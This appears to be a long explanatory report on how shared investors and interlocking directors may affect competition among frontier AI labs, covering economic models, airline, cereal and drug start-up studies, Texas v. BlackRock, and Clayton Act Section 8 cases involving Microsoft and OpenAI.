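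**Votes.** Shareholders elect directors, and Vives cites evidence that directors' careers suffer when shareholders vote against them. *A New Look at Oligopoly* (Azar, 2011) models companies whose shareholders choose the company's objective by majority vote. When every shareholder owns part of every company in the model, the companies behave as though a single monopolist owned them all. But the voting rule can change the result. In the Lab A example, the founder has 40 of the 70 percentage points that count and would win any simple majority vote, so the profit weight would be zero instead of 0.17.

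A shared owner may also support a takeover that other shareholders would reject. If Lab A paid $2 billion too much for Lab B, company Y would lose $0.2 billion on its Lab A shares and gain $0.3 billion on its Lab B shares.

Votes give outside investors little power at Anthropic or OpenAI, because others choose the directors.

**Pay.** A bonus for beating competitors rewards a manager for harming them, so owners with stakes in several competitors have less reason to offer it. Leaving it out of the contract can be enough to soften competition. Antón and colleagues, whose work Vives cites, found that in industries with more common ownership, managers' wealth depended less on their own company's performance. Founders and senior researchers at frontier labs often own a lot of shares in their lab, so they have a strong reason to want it to win, whatever its investors prefer.

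A fund that owns part of two competing labs can tell each lab's managers that it sees no point in a price war. The managers may then guess that their competitor has heard the same thing. Such conversations take little effort and are hard for outsiders to detect, but a fund that passed promises about prices between the labs could face a price-fixing case.

**Replacing managers.** Shareholders can try to remove a chief executive who competes more aggressively than they want. They can also refuse to support attempts to replace one who competes too little. These tactics have little effect on founders who control the board. But investors without votes can still apply pressure, as they did after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

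When a lab sells new shares every few months, its investors can refuse to fund a plan they dislike, even if they have no votes. An established airline, by contrast, can buy aircraft with its earnings and bank loans. When a fund buys the airline's shares on the stock market, the money goes to the previous shareholder, so the fund has no payment to withhold from the airline.

Measures of control based on votes leave out this influence. Suppose X holds only non-voting shares in Lab A, but Lab A cannot complete its next funding round without X's money. If Lab A's managers therefore give X's interests as much weight as they would give a 20% voting stake, the profit weight on Lab B rises from zero to 0.10 (0.02/0.20).

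X may influence Lab A's decisions without asking for anything. Lab A's managers might be choosing between spending $10 billion on coding tools that compete with Lab B's and spending it on a model for drug research, where Lab B does no business. If they expect X to prefer the drug model, they have a reason to choose it.

This matters less if the lab can raise money elsewhere. Few funds could have influenced Anthropic this way in May 2026, when investors were competing for its shares. A young lab with only one possible lead investor would have to consider that investor's other holdings much more carefully. The same investor might also decide not to fund a new competitor, and *Free entry* (2024) cites recent studies suggesting that overlapping ownership reduces the number of new companies.

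### What critics doubt

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but question how much control to attribute to each owner. O'Brien helped develop the formula, but in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019) he described knowledge of how ownership turns into control as "unsettled". NYSBA's slides, *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019), likewise say economists know how to analyse shared ownership in theory but not how to measure control very well.

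Vives reports an estimate that, if control is proportional to shares, the average weight the 1,500 largest US companies put on a competitor's profit relative to their own rose from about 0.35 in 1985 to about 0.70 in 2015. At a weight of 0.70, managers would value a dollar of a competitor's profit as much as 70 cents of their own company's, which is hard to believe of most chief executives.

Index funds own shares in thousands of companies and earn very little from improving any one of them. If a fund charges 0.05% a year, an extra $1 billion in the value of its holdings brings in $500,000 a year in fees, which will not pay for much work on the pricing of AI models. Vives counters that passive investors can still be active owners, since the largest asset managers vote their shares and talk to companies' managers.

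This objection applies less to venture firms, which typically keep about a fifth of the profit on their investments. An extra $1 billion of profit could be worth $200 million to such a firm, which gives it a stronger reason than an index fund has to influence a lab's managers. But a venture firm often has only a small stake and no board seat at a frontier lab, so it has fewer votes than an index fund.

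An index fund may also own the labs' customers. O'Brien lists holdings across many industries as a separate problem for the theory. If higher AI prices cost banks and software companies more than they added to the labs' profits, a fund that owned all of them could lose overall.

**Founder control.** A founder who owns no part of any rival wants the lab to win, and if that founder alone controls the lab, the formula gives a weight of zero. Founders with most of the votes but a small share of the profits are harder to fit into the formula, because it multiplies their votes by that small share.

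The formula does not account for control by a body with no financial stake, such as Anthropic's trust, so it is a poor guide to what managers at such a lab will do. Suppose a trust with no shares elected most of Lab A's directors. Its control times its share would be zero in both halves of the formula, so the profit weight would stay at 0.17. Yet the trust could tell the managers to ignore Lab B's profits, or to put safety ahead of everyone's profits.

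Directors have a fiduciary duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders as a group, and have no duty to protect a shareholder's other investments. If Lab A's directors turned down a profitable price cut to help Lab B, Lab A's founder could sue them. Fund managers also have duties to their clients. A venture firm may own shares in OpenAI through one fund and Anthropic through another, with different clients in each. If it held OpenAI back to help Anthropic, it would breach its duty to the first fund's clients.

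These duties make it dangerous for directors to favour a rival openly, but they are less effective against choices that have another plausible explanation. Directors can say they rejected the price cut because it was risky, and courts rarely second-guess such business decisions. An investor without a board seat has no general duty to put more money into a lab, so directors' duties offer little protection against a refusal to fund an aggressive plan.

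### Why the effect on research could go either way

Shared owners generally lose when two of their companies compete on price, but they may gain when one of the companies does research. If Lab A builds a better model, it takes business from Lab B, so an owner of both loses through Lab B part of what it gains through Lab A. But Lab B may also learn from Lab A's work by reading its papers, hiring its staff or studying its model's answers, and the shared owner benefits from that too.

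López and Vives (2019) model both effects together in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*. Identical companies choose how much to produce and how much to spend on research that lowers their production costs. A spillover rate between 0 and 1 measures how much of one company's research also helps the others. In the simplest version, at a rate of 0.5, research that saves Lab A ten cents per unit saves Lab B five cents per unit.

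Suppose a research project costs $105 million and would save Lab A $100 million. Lab B has the same sales, so it would save $50 million. Without shared owners, Lab A turns the project down. With a profit weight of one-sixth, Lab A also counts $8.3 million of Lab B's savings. The total is then $108.3 million, so Lab A goes ahead.

However, shared owners also lead both labs to charge more and sell less, so the savings apply to fewer units. If sales at each lab fell by a tenth, the total benefit would drop to $97.5 million and Lab A would reject the project. The spillover rate largely determines which effect is stronger.

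| Spillovers | Effect of more shared ownership on research | Effect on output | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Falls | Falls | Worse off |
| Intermediate | Rises | Falls | Worse off |
| High | Rises | Rises | Better off |

If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, shared ownership increases research once the spillover rate exceeds 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of companies. This threshold is one-third for two labs and one-sixth for five. López and Vives cite an average rate of 0.4 to 0.5 across US companies, with large differences between industries. At that average, shared ownership of two labs would increase research.

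Customers need much more than that to benefit, because the savings from research have to outweigh the effects of weaker competition. In one of López and Vives's simulations, with a spillover rate of 0.8, customers gained only if there were at least seven companies. In another, with the same rate but a different demand curve, shared ownership brought no overall benefit with fewer than five companies, even counting the companies' own profits. So under this model, customers are unlikely to benefit if there are only a few frontier labs.

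In the model, profits rise with shared ownership at every spillover rate. Investors therefore have a reason to buy shares in several competitors whether or not customers benefit, so their eagerness to own both OpenAI and Anthropic is not evidence of whether the public benefits or is harmed.

The case for shared ownership is stronger if companies commit to research before they compete for customers, as labs do when they sign long contracts for computing power. When spillovers are high, each company then spends too little on research, because its research would also strengthen its competitors. Shared owners reduce this problem, since they also profit from the competitors' success.

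The European Commission took a less favourable view of shared ownership when it reviewed the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont in 2017. Many of the same investors held shares in the large agrochemical companies, and the Commission saw this as a sign that those companies competed less in developing new products.

Vives recommends that authorities scrutinize shared ownership most closely in concentrated industries with low spillovers. Frontier AI is concentrated, but its spillovers are hard to judge. Labs have often matched each other's advances within months, which suggests that much of their knowledge spreads. A method of running models more cheaply may stay secret for longer, because customers see only the price. Much of the labs' research also aims to make AI more capable rather than cheaper to run, and López and Vives's economic model does not cover that kind of research.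 A lab with a more capable model can take a competitor's best customers even at a higher price, and a shared owner would have to weigh that loss against whatever the competitor learned from the advance.

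## What studies of shared ownership have found

In theory, investors who own several companies in the same industry tend to weaken price competition between them, but can either increase or reduce research. Evidence is therefore needed to judge whether investors with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic do any harm, and economists have studied shared ownership in industries with better data. They have argued longest about airlines, whose largest shareholders are mostly asset managers. Studies of drug start-ups are more relevant to AI, because the venture firms behind those start-ups decide which of them get more money.

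### Airline fares

The US government publishes detailed data on domestic air fares, and economists can treat each route as a separate market. An airline may share most of its large shareholders with its competitor on one route and few with its competitor on another. Researchers can therefore compare one airline's fares across routes in the same quarter, which removes the effect of anything that changes all its fares at once, such as the price of fuel.

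In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) calculated a modified concentration index for airline routes from 2001 to 2014. The index adds an amount for shared owners to the usual measure of concentration. Shared owners added about 2,000 points, ten times the increase that US merger guidelines then presumed likely to strengthen market power. A merger of two airlines with 32% of a route each would add about as much (2 × 32 × 32). Fares tended to rise on routes where the amount added for shared owners rose.

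The index also depends on market shares, so the correlation could arise without any influence from owners. Azar and colleagues therefore also studied a deal that had little to do with airlines, BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors (BGI), another large asset manager. If BlackRock had held more of one airline on a route and BGI more of its competitor, the deal gave BlackRock both stakes. Tecu (2021), one of the three economists, recounts in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years* that fares rose more on routes where the deal increased common ownership than on similar routes where it did not. IESE Insight puts the increase at 10 to 12% on certain routes.

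The timing of the BGI deal weakens studies that rely on it, because the financial crisis had just hit some companies much harder than others. Katharina Lewellen and Michelle Lowry attributed some of the effects found in such studies to the crisis. After adjusting for it, they found little robust evidence that shared owners change what companies do.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, challenged the main correlation between common ownership and fares by recalculating the ownership index in two ways. The index still moved with fares when they combined real market shares with made-up ownership data, but the link disappeared when they used real ownership data and held market shares at one quarter's level. They concluded that market shares, not ownership, explained the 2018 result.

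Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects…”*, found an error in the frozen version of the index. When an airline left a route, Dennis and colleagues set its share to zero without raising the others' shares, so the total fell below 100%. If four airlines each have 25% of a route and each values a dollar of the others' profit at 50 cents, shared ownership adds 3,750 points to the index. When one airline leaves, the frozen version falls to 1,875 points, even though the remaining airlines have the same owners. Fares often rise when an airline leaves, so the error could hide a real link between shared ownership and higher fares.

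Azar and colleagues built a corrected version of the index from the quarterly changes in ownership among airlines that stayed on a route. A 1,000-point increase was associated with fares 0.6% to 0.85% higher. When they used the corrected version to isolate the part of the original index that came from ownership, the estimated effect was larger than the 2018 estimate.

How much influence each shareholder had is harder to settle. The 2018 study relied on the number of shares that investors reported they could vote. Dennis and colleagues found that investors filled in these reports inconsistently, and that the study's result was no longer statistically significant under other assumptions about influence. At least one major airline was also in bankruptcy in half of the quarters, and the link weakened considerably when Dennis and colleagues assumed that a bankrupt airline's shareholders had no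 control. Tecu replied that control in bankruptcy passes to lenders, who may include the same institutions, and that leaving out the bankruptcy periods entirely made the result stronger.

The frozen-share test no longer counts against the airline result, but the result still depends on assumptions about influence that nobody can observe directly. Shared owners may also push fares down, since an investor that owns hotels and consulting firms as well as airlines has reason to want cheap flights. According to Tecu, Azar and Vives found that common ownership within the airline industry raised fares, while owners' stakes in other industries lowered them.

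### Cereal prices and managers' pay

*Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) compares two theories of how cereal makers set prices, and does not use the concentration index. In the first theory, managers maximise their own company's profit. In the second, they also put some weight on competitors' profits because the companies share owners.

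Each theory implies a different production cost. Suppose a box of cereal sells for $4. If the own-profit theory implies a markup of $1, the box must cost $3 to make, and if the shared-owner theory implies a markup of $1.50, it must cost $2.50. Suppose an asset manager then buys more shares in two cereal makers, and the shared-owner theory predicts that the markup will rise to $1.70. If the price stays at $4, that theory implies the cost has fallen to $2.30. But the cost of oats does not depend on who owns the companies' shares, so a theory that repeatedly implies such changes is probably wrong.

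Using detailed data on shoppers and store sales, Backus and colleagues found that the own-profit theory fitted better, which suggests that managers did not act on the interests of shared owners. They calculated that if managers had done so, the effect on prices would have been large, so shared ownership did have the potential to cause harm.

Findings about the cereal industry may not generalise well. By far the largest shareholder of Kellogg, one of the main producers, was a charitable foundation's trust, which may have different goals from an ordinary investor. The study is therefore less informative about airlines or banks, but perhaps more informative about OpenAI, where a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors.

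Shared owners may also affect managers without instructing them. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz found that executives' wealth depends less on company performance where common ownership is higher. They argue that an executive with less to gain may put off unpleasant cost cuts, and that a company with higher costs competes less hard. This mechanism doesn't require fund managers to set prices, so it isn't open to the objection that no fund manager could tell Delta what to charge from Atlanta to Boston.

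Diversified funds spend little effort on any single company, so weak incentives could also arise simply because these funds tolerate bad pay contracts everywhere. Tecu accepts that possibility and considers it consistent with the theory, because a large owner with money in only one company would have pushed its managers harder. On that reading, the harm comes mostly from the loss of such owners, which frontier labs still have in their founders and early employees.

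### Drug start-ups that share a venture investor

In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Taylor, Li and Liu (2023) studied venture firms that owned parts of competing drug start-ups. Their data covered 1,045 projects in the first phase of human trials, run by 481 US start-ups and funded by 764 venture firms, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How common ownership of start-ups improves innovation efficiency*. Li, Liu and Taylor reported in an earlier version of the paper that 39% of the start-ups had a venture investor that also backed a close competitor.

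One study examined how drug start-ups responded when a competitor made progress on a closely related drug. If the two companies shared a venture investor, the one that had fallen behind was less likely to advance its own project or get more venture funding. Investors also steered these start-ups towards projects that did not overlap with the leader's, so a start-up could lose its project and still survive.

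An invented example shows why a shared investor would do this. Two start-ups are testing similar drugs, and each drug has a 50% chance of working. The start-up that is behind must spend another $100 million to finish. A drug with no competitor would earn $400 million, but if both drugs work, each would earn $150 million.

| If the second start-up continues | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Its own earnings: 0.5 × (0.5 × $400 million + 0.5 × $150 million) | $137.5 million |
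| The leader's loss if both drugs work: 0.25 × $250 million | −$62.5 million |
| Gain to the two companies together | $75 million |

An investor in the second start-up alone would spend the $100 million, because it expects $137.5 million back. An investor with equal stakes in both would stop the project, because the two companies together gain only $75 million.

Stopping the second trial saves $100 million in research spending. But the chance that patients get at least one drug falls from 75% to 50%, and they lose the 25% chance of two drugs that compete on price. The loss is smaller if the drugs are so alike that they would succeed or fail together, because the second trial would then add little.

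Taylor and colleagues found signs of both motives. The effects were stronger where research was expensive, which fits a wish to avoid paying for the same work twice. They were also stronger where the technologies were similar and few other companies competed, which fits a wish to protect the surviving project from competition. In the earlier version, the researchers emphasised harm to competition, which they described as limited to certain circumstances, such as markets with few competitors and venture firms with larger stakes. In the published version, they concluded that shared venture investors appeared to benefit society overall.

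Investors may have cut some projects because they expected them to fail, not because of either motive. An investor who sees the leader's confidential results also learns whether a similar drug is likely to work.

### Start-ups in other industries

Other studies of venture capital suggest that sharing an investor can help start-ups raise money. Ofer Eldar and Jillian Grennan studied what happened after states let companies waive claims against directors and investors who pursue competing business opportunities. Venture firms then invested more within the same industry, and start-ups that shared an investor raised more capital, failed less often and were more often sold or listed successfully. They attributed this mainly to venture investors who sat on several boards and passed useful information between companies.

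These studies report what happened to start-ups and investors, not to customers. Start-ups might fail less often because they get better advice or because they compete less, and weaker competition would be bad for customers.

The order in which an investor backs two competitors seems to matter too. Leccese compared start-ups that shared an investor with a competitor in the same business area to start-ups that did not. Those the investor backed second raised more money and were more likely to get further funding. Those backed first did worse, unless the investor backed the competitor in the same year. A founder who asks an early investor not to fund a rival may therefore have a reason besides leaks, since the investor can shift attention and money to the newer company.

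Shared owners may also discourage a company from entering a competitor's market. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol studied generic drug makers deciding whether to copy a branded drug that was losing its legal protection. A typical increase in common ownership between the brand's maker and a generic company reduced the generic company's chance of entering by roughly a tenth. Generic drugs take a large part of a brand's profit, so an investor in both companies has a reason to prefer that the generic company delay entry. Patients lose less if another generic maker enters instead, so the effect on prices depends on how many others are ready to enter.

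### What applies to AI labs

None of these studies covers AI labs, and no industry in them is a close match.

| | Airlines | Drug start-ups | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main shared owners | Asset managers with a few per cent each | Venture firms, often with large stakes | Funds with small stakes, and cloud companies with some large ones |
| Need for investors' money | Occasional | Constant until a drug is sold | Constant for young labs, less so for listed ones |
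| Who controls the company | Directors elected by shareholders | Founders and venture investors | Often founders, a trust or a nonprofit |
| Close competitors | Few on most routes | Often few for one type of drug | Few |

The evidence from drug companies applies best to young AI labs. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab need investors' money for their next model, much as a drug start-up needs it for its next trial. Taylor and colleagues found the strongest effects where research is extremely expensive, companies use similar technology and there are few competitors, as is the case for these labs. If a larger lab released a model that did what a young lab's unfinished model was meant to do, an investor in both might well prefer the young lab to try something else, such as models for chemistry.

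Most funds have stakes too small to give them much reason to hold back a competitor. An investor with a fraction of one per cent of OpenAI loses little when a competitor succeeds, and rarely has enough influence to stop the competitor's work. A cloud company such as Amazon has much more at risk, though it also gains from selling computing power to both labs.

Dropping the company that has fallen behind is also riskier for investors in AI than in drugs. A drug trial eventually shows whether a treatment works, whereas a lab that looks like a poor second can overtake the leader within a year or two. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who had dropped Anthropic as the weaker of the two in late 2024, when Claude had only a small share of the US market, would have given up on a company that listed at more than $1 trillion. Investors may therefore be slower to drop a lab than a drug project.

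The airline studies become more relevant as labs list their shares, because index funds will then own several competing AI companies, as they already own Apple and Microsoft. In mid-2016 Vanguard held 6.05% of Apple and 6.41% of Microsoft, according to Azar and colleagues, and BlackRock held between 5.7% and 5.8% of each. But airline shareholders can vote out directors, whereas at Anthropic the founders, through a special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the board. Even a large effect of shared ownership among airlines would therefore be weak evidence of an effect at Anthropic.

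Researchers could test for the drug pattern directly by identifying when a leading lab released a product similar to one a smaller lab was developing, then comparing how the smaller lab's shared and unshared investors acted in its next funding round. If the shared investors withdrew more often, that would be much more relevant evidence than the studies of airlines or cereal.

### Section 7 and its exemption for investors

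Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. It exempts investors who buy shares "solely for investment" and do not use them "by voting or otherwise" to substantially lessen competition or try to do so. Because of the words "or otherwise", a private conversation with managers can count as using the shares, just as a vote can.

A fund that buys 2% of two labs because it expects the shares to rise meets the first condition. If it then urges both labs to stop cutting prices, it may fail the second. Even without the exemption, an investor is liable only if a plaintiff proves that the purchase or use of the shares is likely to harm competition.

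The leading case is *United States v. du Pont* (1957). The chemical company du Pont owned 23% of General Motors and also sold it paint and fabrics. The Supreme Court held that du Pont had used its stake to win General Motors' business at other suppliers' expense. The government sued about 30 years after du Pont bought the shares, and the Court held that it could sue whenever the stake threatened competition. In a later case, the Court read "acquisition" to include keeping what one has bought. An investor that qualified for the exemption when it joined a funding round can therefore lose it years later.

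Regulators have occasionally used Section 7 against financial investors. The Justice Department sued a bank that had acquired stakes of 27% and 14% in two substantial competitors. In 2007 the FTC challenged two private equity firms' plan to buy 22.6% of one company when they already owned half of its competitor. These stakes were much larger than most funds' stakes in AI labs.

### *Texas v. BlackRock*

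In November 2024, Texas and ten other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers. Two more states joined later. Together, the three firms owned between 8.3% and 34.2% of each of nine listed coal producers. The states alleged that the firms used those shares to make the producers mine less coal, violating Section 7 of the Clayton Act, and agreed with one another to do so, violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

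The alleged motive differed partly from the one in economists' models. The states relied heavily on the firms' membership in climate groups whose members promised to work towards net-zero emissions. They said the firms then questioned coal companies' managers or voted against their directors, while also profiting from higher coal prices.

The states compared 2019 with 2022:

| Type of coal | Change in price | Change in the listed producers' output |
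|---|---|---|
| South Powder River Basin coal | +21.2% | −18.2% |
| Thermal coal | +25.5% | −19.2% |

Private producers in the South Powder River Basin raised output by 6.1% over the same period. The investment firms replied that 2020 was the right starting point, because the pandemic had reduced demand for coal, and that output had grown since. S&P Global (2025) reported that broader economic and logistical forces appeared to have held back US coal production.

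SIFMA (2025), a trade group for securities firms, argued that it would be unprecedented to hold an investor liable merely for owning and voting minority stakes in competitors. In May 2025 the Department of Justice and the FTC filed a joint statement that mostly supported the states. The agencies called the investment exemption narrow and said that a stake can harm competition without giving its owner control. They also endorsed the theory that common owners can violate Section 7 by using their shares to weaken competition. But they said asset managers could still discuss good governance and oversight with a company's directors.

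On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let most of the case go ahead. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) that he knew of no court that had decided whether common ownership by investors can ever violate Section 7, and he found nothing in the statute that ruled out such a violation. He stressed that the alleged offence was how the firms had used their shares, not simply that they owned parts of several competitors.

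Kernodle called whether the three firms had an agreement "a close call". The firms had joined the climate groups at similar times, taken similar steps afterwards and had common motives, which he considered enough for the case to continue. At that stage he had to assume that the states' factual allegations were true. xAI faced a harder test in its claim about OpenAI's investors because it asked for an order before trial and so had to produce evidence.

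Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025) cautioned against treating the ruling as a verdict on investors' climate policies. Judge Kernodle had not yet examined the economic evidence, and the exemption still lets investors promote many ways of managing climate risk.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied any wrongdoing. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, it also accepted five years of "Passivity Commitments". Vanguard may not urge a company to cut its carbon emissions, or sell or threaten to sell shares to influence a company's actions. It must also try to let more of its funds' investors choose how their shares are voted. These terms show what the states wanted rather than what the law requires, because a settlement sets no precedent.

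BlackRock and State Street asked the court in March 2026 to reject part of the remaining case, and the states opposed the request in April. In May the two firms argued that the link between their investments and household electricity prices "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties", as Law360 reported. The only ruling on the theory so far is a preliminary one by a single trial judge.

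### How Section 7 could apply to investors in AI labs

The Texas ruling poses little risk to most funds with small stakes in two labs, because a fund would have to use its shares to weaken competition, and hoping that both companies do well is not enough. The ruling also gives a fund a reason to stay out of decisions about prices or products at a lab if it also holds shares in a competitor.

Section 7 is less suited to the pattern in drug start-ups, where a shared investor declines to put more money into the company that is behind. The statute covers buying shares and using shares the investor already has, and an investor that declines to buy more may have done neither. A plaintiff would have a better argument if the investor had told the lab to drop a competing product or lose its funding, but the plaintiff would still need evidence of that conversation.

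Cloud companies cannot rely on the exemption so easily. Amazon bought into Anthropic while also selling it computing power, so it is hard to argue that Amazon invested solely for a return on the shares. Its position resembles that of du Pont, which also owned a large part of a major customer, General Motors. Du Pont had 23% of General Motors' votes and Amazon has none at Anthropic, but Amazon's influence through a supply contract might still count if it used its shares to reinforce that influence. A plaintiff would then have to show that other suppliers or labs had suffered, which would be difficult because Anthropic also has large contracts with Google and SpaceX.

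The Texas case also matters to investors who worry about AI risk. If several funds with stakes in the main labs agreed to vote against directors unless every lab delayed its next model by six months, they would be acting together to restrict what competing labs produce. Kernodle wrote that good moral motives do not excuse an antitrust violation. A single fund asking a lab to strengthen its board's oversight of dangerous models would be much closer to the governance discussions that the federal agencies said remain lawful.

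## People and firms with a place on two boards

Owning shares in two competing labs violates Section 7 of the Clayton Act only if a plaintiff proves that the ownership is likely to harm competition. Section 8 of the same Act prohibits one person from being a director of two competing companies above a certain size, even if nobody proves harm. Congress adopted this rule in 1914, largely because of a dispute about who controlled Americans' access to capital.

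### The bankers on every board

In 1912 a House of Representatives committee led by Arsène Pujo began investigating whether a few New York bankers controlled American finance. Investment banks such as J.P. Morgan & Co. had gained the power to appoint directors at many large companies and used it to coordinate those companies, according to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives. The committee argued that this "money trust" monopolised access to capital, according to *Ownership and Control of American Public Corporations, 1880-1920* by Frydman, Hilt and Mostrom.

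Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, brought the issue to a wide public in *Other People's Money* (1913). He described a partly invented chain of deals. A railway sells bonds to J. P. Morgan's bank, which borrows the money from a trust company and resells the bonds to an insurer. The railway spends the money on rails from United States Steel, which buys electrical supplies from General Electric. Morgan or one of his partners sat on the board of every company in the chain.

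Brandeis thought a bank should base its lending decisions only on the interest rate and the risk, and had no right to use its power to build up some businesses and destroy others. He charged that practically no large enterprise could succeed without the investment bankers' participation or approval. He wrote that one reason was that railways and industrial trusts had grown too big for local banks to finance. Frontier labs are also too big for local banks to finance, though they have more possible sources of funding than a railway did in 1912.

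Brandeis also doubted that a director with a conflict of interest could solve the problem by not voting. He thought such a director's most effective work happened before any vote, "subtly, and without provable participation".

Brandeis wanted Congress to ban shared directors at companies that merely do business with each other, as well as at competitors, but Section 8 of the Clayton Act applies only to competitors. It therefore allows an executive of a cloud company to sit on the board of a lab that rents the company's servers, unless the cloud company also competes with the lab by selling its own models.

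Many directors resigned after the law passed, but the effect did not last. In the 1930s, 225 of the 250 largest American corporations still shared a director with another company, though not necessarily with a competitor. The economist Roma Poberejsky, who reports this history in *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), counted only 11 Justice Department cases over interlocks up to 2022, out of 2,368 antitrust cases.

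### What the ban covers

A person breaks Section 8 by serving at the same time as a director or officer of two competing corporations. Two companies count as competitors if an agreement between them to stop competing would violate the antitrust laws. The ban applies if each has more than $54,402,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits, according to the FTC, which adjusts the figure every year. The current figure took effect on 16 January 2026, according to the law firm Cadwalader's *FTC Announces 2026 Thresholds for Merger Control Filings under HSR Act* (2026). Any lab able to train a frontier model is likely to exceed this threshold.

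The law makes three exceptions for companies that compete only a little. The examples here are invented.

| Exception | Example |
|---|---|
| Either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200 | A leading lab and a new lab with no product on sale |
| Either company's competing sales are below 2% of its total sales | A lab and a cloud company that sells $5 billion of AI models out of total sales of $300 billion |
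| Each company's competing sales are below 4% of its total sales | Two conglomerates that each get 3% of their sales from AI models |

The exception for small sales leaves a large gap in AI, because a young lab can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything. A director of OpenAI could lawfully join such a lab's board while it decides what to build and whom to raise money from. Miles, Lemley and Van Loo (2025), in *Anticompetitive Directors*, describe the same gap in biotechnology, where a company may develop a drug for years before it has any revenue. They suggest extending the ban to companies with a realistic chance of competing in the future.

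The 2% exception favours very large companies. The cloud company in the table could sell almost $6 billion of competing models a year before losing the exception, even if that were more than the lab's entire revenue.

A director who was eligible when elected has one year to leave if a later change makes it illegal to sit on both boards. Suppose a partner at a venture firm joins the boards of a leading lab and a new lab in 2026, and the new lab's sales pass the limit in March 2027. The partner has until March 2028 to give up one of the seats.

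In *TRW v. FTC* (1981), the Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff need not show that an interlock affected competition, because the ban is meant to remove the temptation before any harm occurs. The usual remedy is mild, however, since the director resigns and the companies keep whatever they gained in the meantime. Miles and colleagues therefore want courts to treat an interlock as additional evidence of collusion when a market shows other signs of it, because collusion carries heavy fines and criminal penalties.

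### Observers, subsidiaries and partners in one firm

**Observers.** Section 8 names only directors and officers. But observers learn the same secrets as directors, so a rule meant to stop rivals from exchanging secrets would achieve little if it ignored observers. In *Square D v. Schneider* (1991), a federal judge in New York refused to let a company avoid the ban by giving its agents on a competitor's board a title other than director. In January 2025, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission argued that an observer may sometimes count as a director, for example if a company uses one to get into meetings that Section 8 would otherwise bar it from.

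Courts have disagreed about whether the ban covers directors of a parent company when it is the subsidiary that competes. In *Kennecott v. Curtiss-Wright* (1978), the Second Circuit declined to adopt a general rule that it does. In 1981, the Ninth Circuit considered how much control the parent had over the subsidiary's business, though the Supreme Court reversed that decision for other reasons. The question matters for groups such as Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google makes the Gemini models.

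A venture firm can place one partner on the board of Lab A and another on the board of Lab B, so that no individual sits on both. Section 8 of the Clayton Act may still apply, because the Act defines a "person" to include a company. A plaintiff would argue that the firm itself serves on both boards through its partners.

*Reading v. Oaktree* (2003) has the fullest discussion of the theory that a firm can serve on two boards through its deputies. A federal court in New York let such a claim against an investment firm go forward. The judge imagined that Geppetto, a director of one company, gets Pinocchio elected to a competitor's board and dictates each of his votes. Geppetto then serves on both boards in any meaningful sense. But a plaintiff has to prove that the two directors act as the firm's deputies and not on their own judgement.

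Miles and colleagues think many venture partners would fit that description. Their firm can instruct them, judge the results and dismiss them, and it has often invested in both companies. A venture firm could reply that each partner owes a duty to the company whose board they joined, and that founders choose a partner for personal experience. This would be more convincing if the firm kept the two partners' files apart and didn't discuss either company at its general meetings. The Supreme Court has never decided the issue.

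### Microsoft's two ties to OpenAI's board

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and sat on OpenAI's from March 2018 to March 2023, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The federal agencies, summarising the plaintiffs' complaint, said the overlap began in March 2017.

Hoffman was a director of both companies, but they may not have competed enough for the ban to apply. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before he left. If that release made the two companies competitors, he may have left within the one-year grace period. Microsoft also had total sales of roughly $200 billion a year, so the 2% exception would have allowed it about $4 billion of sales that competed with OpenAI's. Its own AI products were new and may well have brought in less.

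Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who worked on partnerships, was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. By then ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were competing for many of the same users, so it would have been easier to prove that the two companies were competitors. But a court would have had to decide whether an observer can count as a director and whether Templeton attended as Microsoft's deputy.

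Musk and his fellow plaintiffs challenged both ties in November 2024, in the same lawsuit as xAI's boycott claim. They asked the court to bar any interlock between the two companies and any use of information that Microsoft had improperly obtained through one. The federal agencies took no position on whether either tie was illegal, but they urged the judge not to let companies avoid Section 8 by changing the form of a tie, such as by sending an agent or an observer instead of a director.

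The agencies also argued that a resignation does not by itself end a case, because a company that broke the rule once may do so again with a different director, and secrets a director has passed on remain useful after he or she leaves. In *United States v. W.T. Grant* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a case about interlocks was not moot even though the director resigned soon after the government sued.

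Judge Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because its director was still serving when the lawsuit began. A plaintiff seeking a court order must show an injury that exists or is about to happen when the suit is filed. Hoffman had left well over a year before the plaintiffs raised the issue, and Templeton had left four months before. Musk's first complaint, in August 2024, did not mention Section 8, and a Section 8 claim made then would still have been a few weeks too late.

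The plaintiffs argued that the ties might resume, and cited interviews in which Hoffman suggested he was unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board. The judge found this far too little to show a real threat, and dismissed the claim in March 2025 for lack of standing. She did not discuss the agencies' point about secrets a director still knows after resigning.

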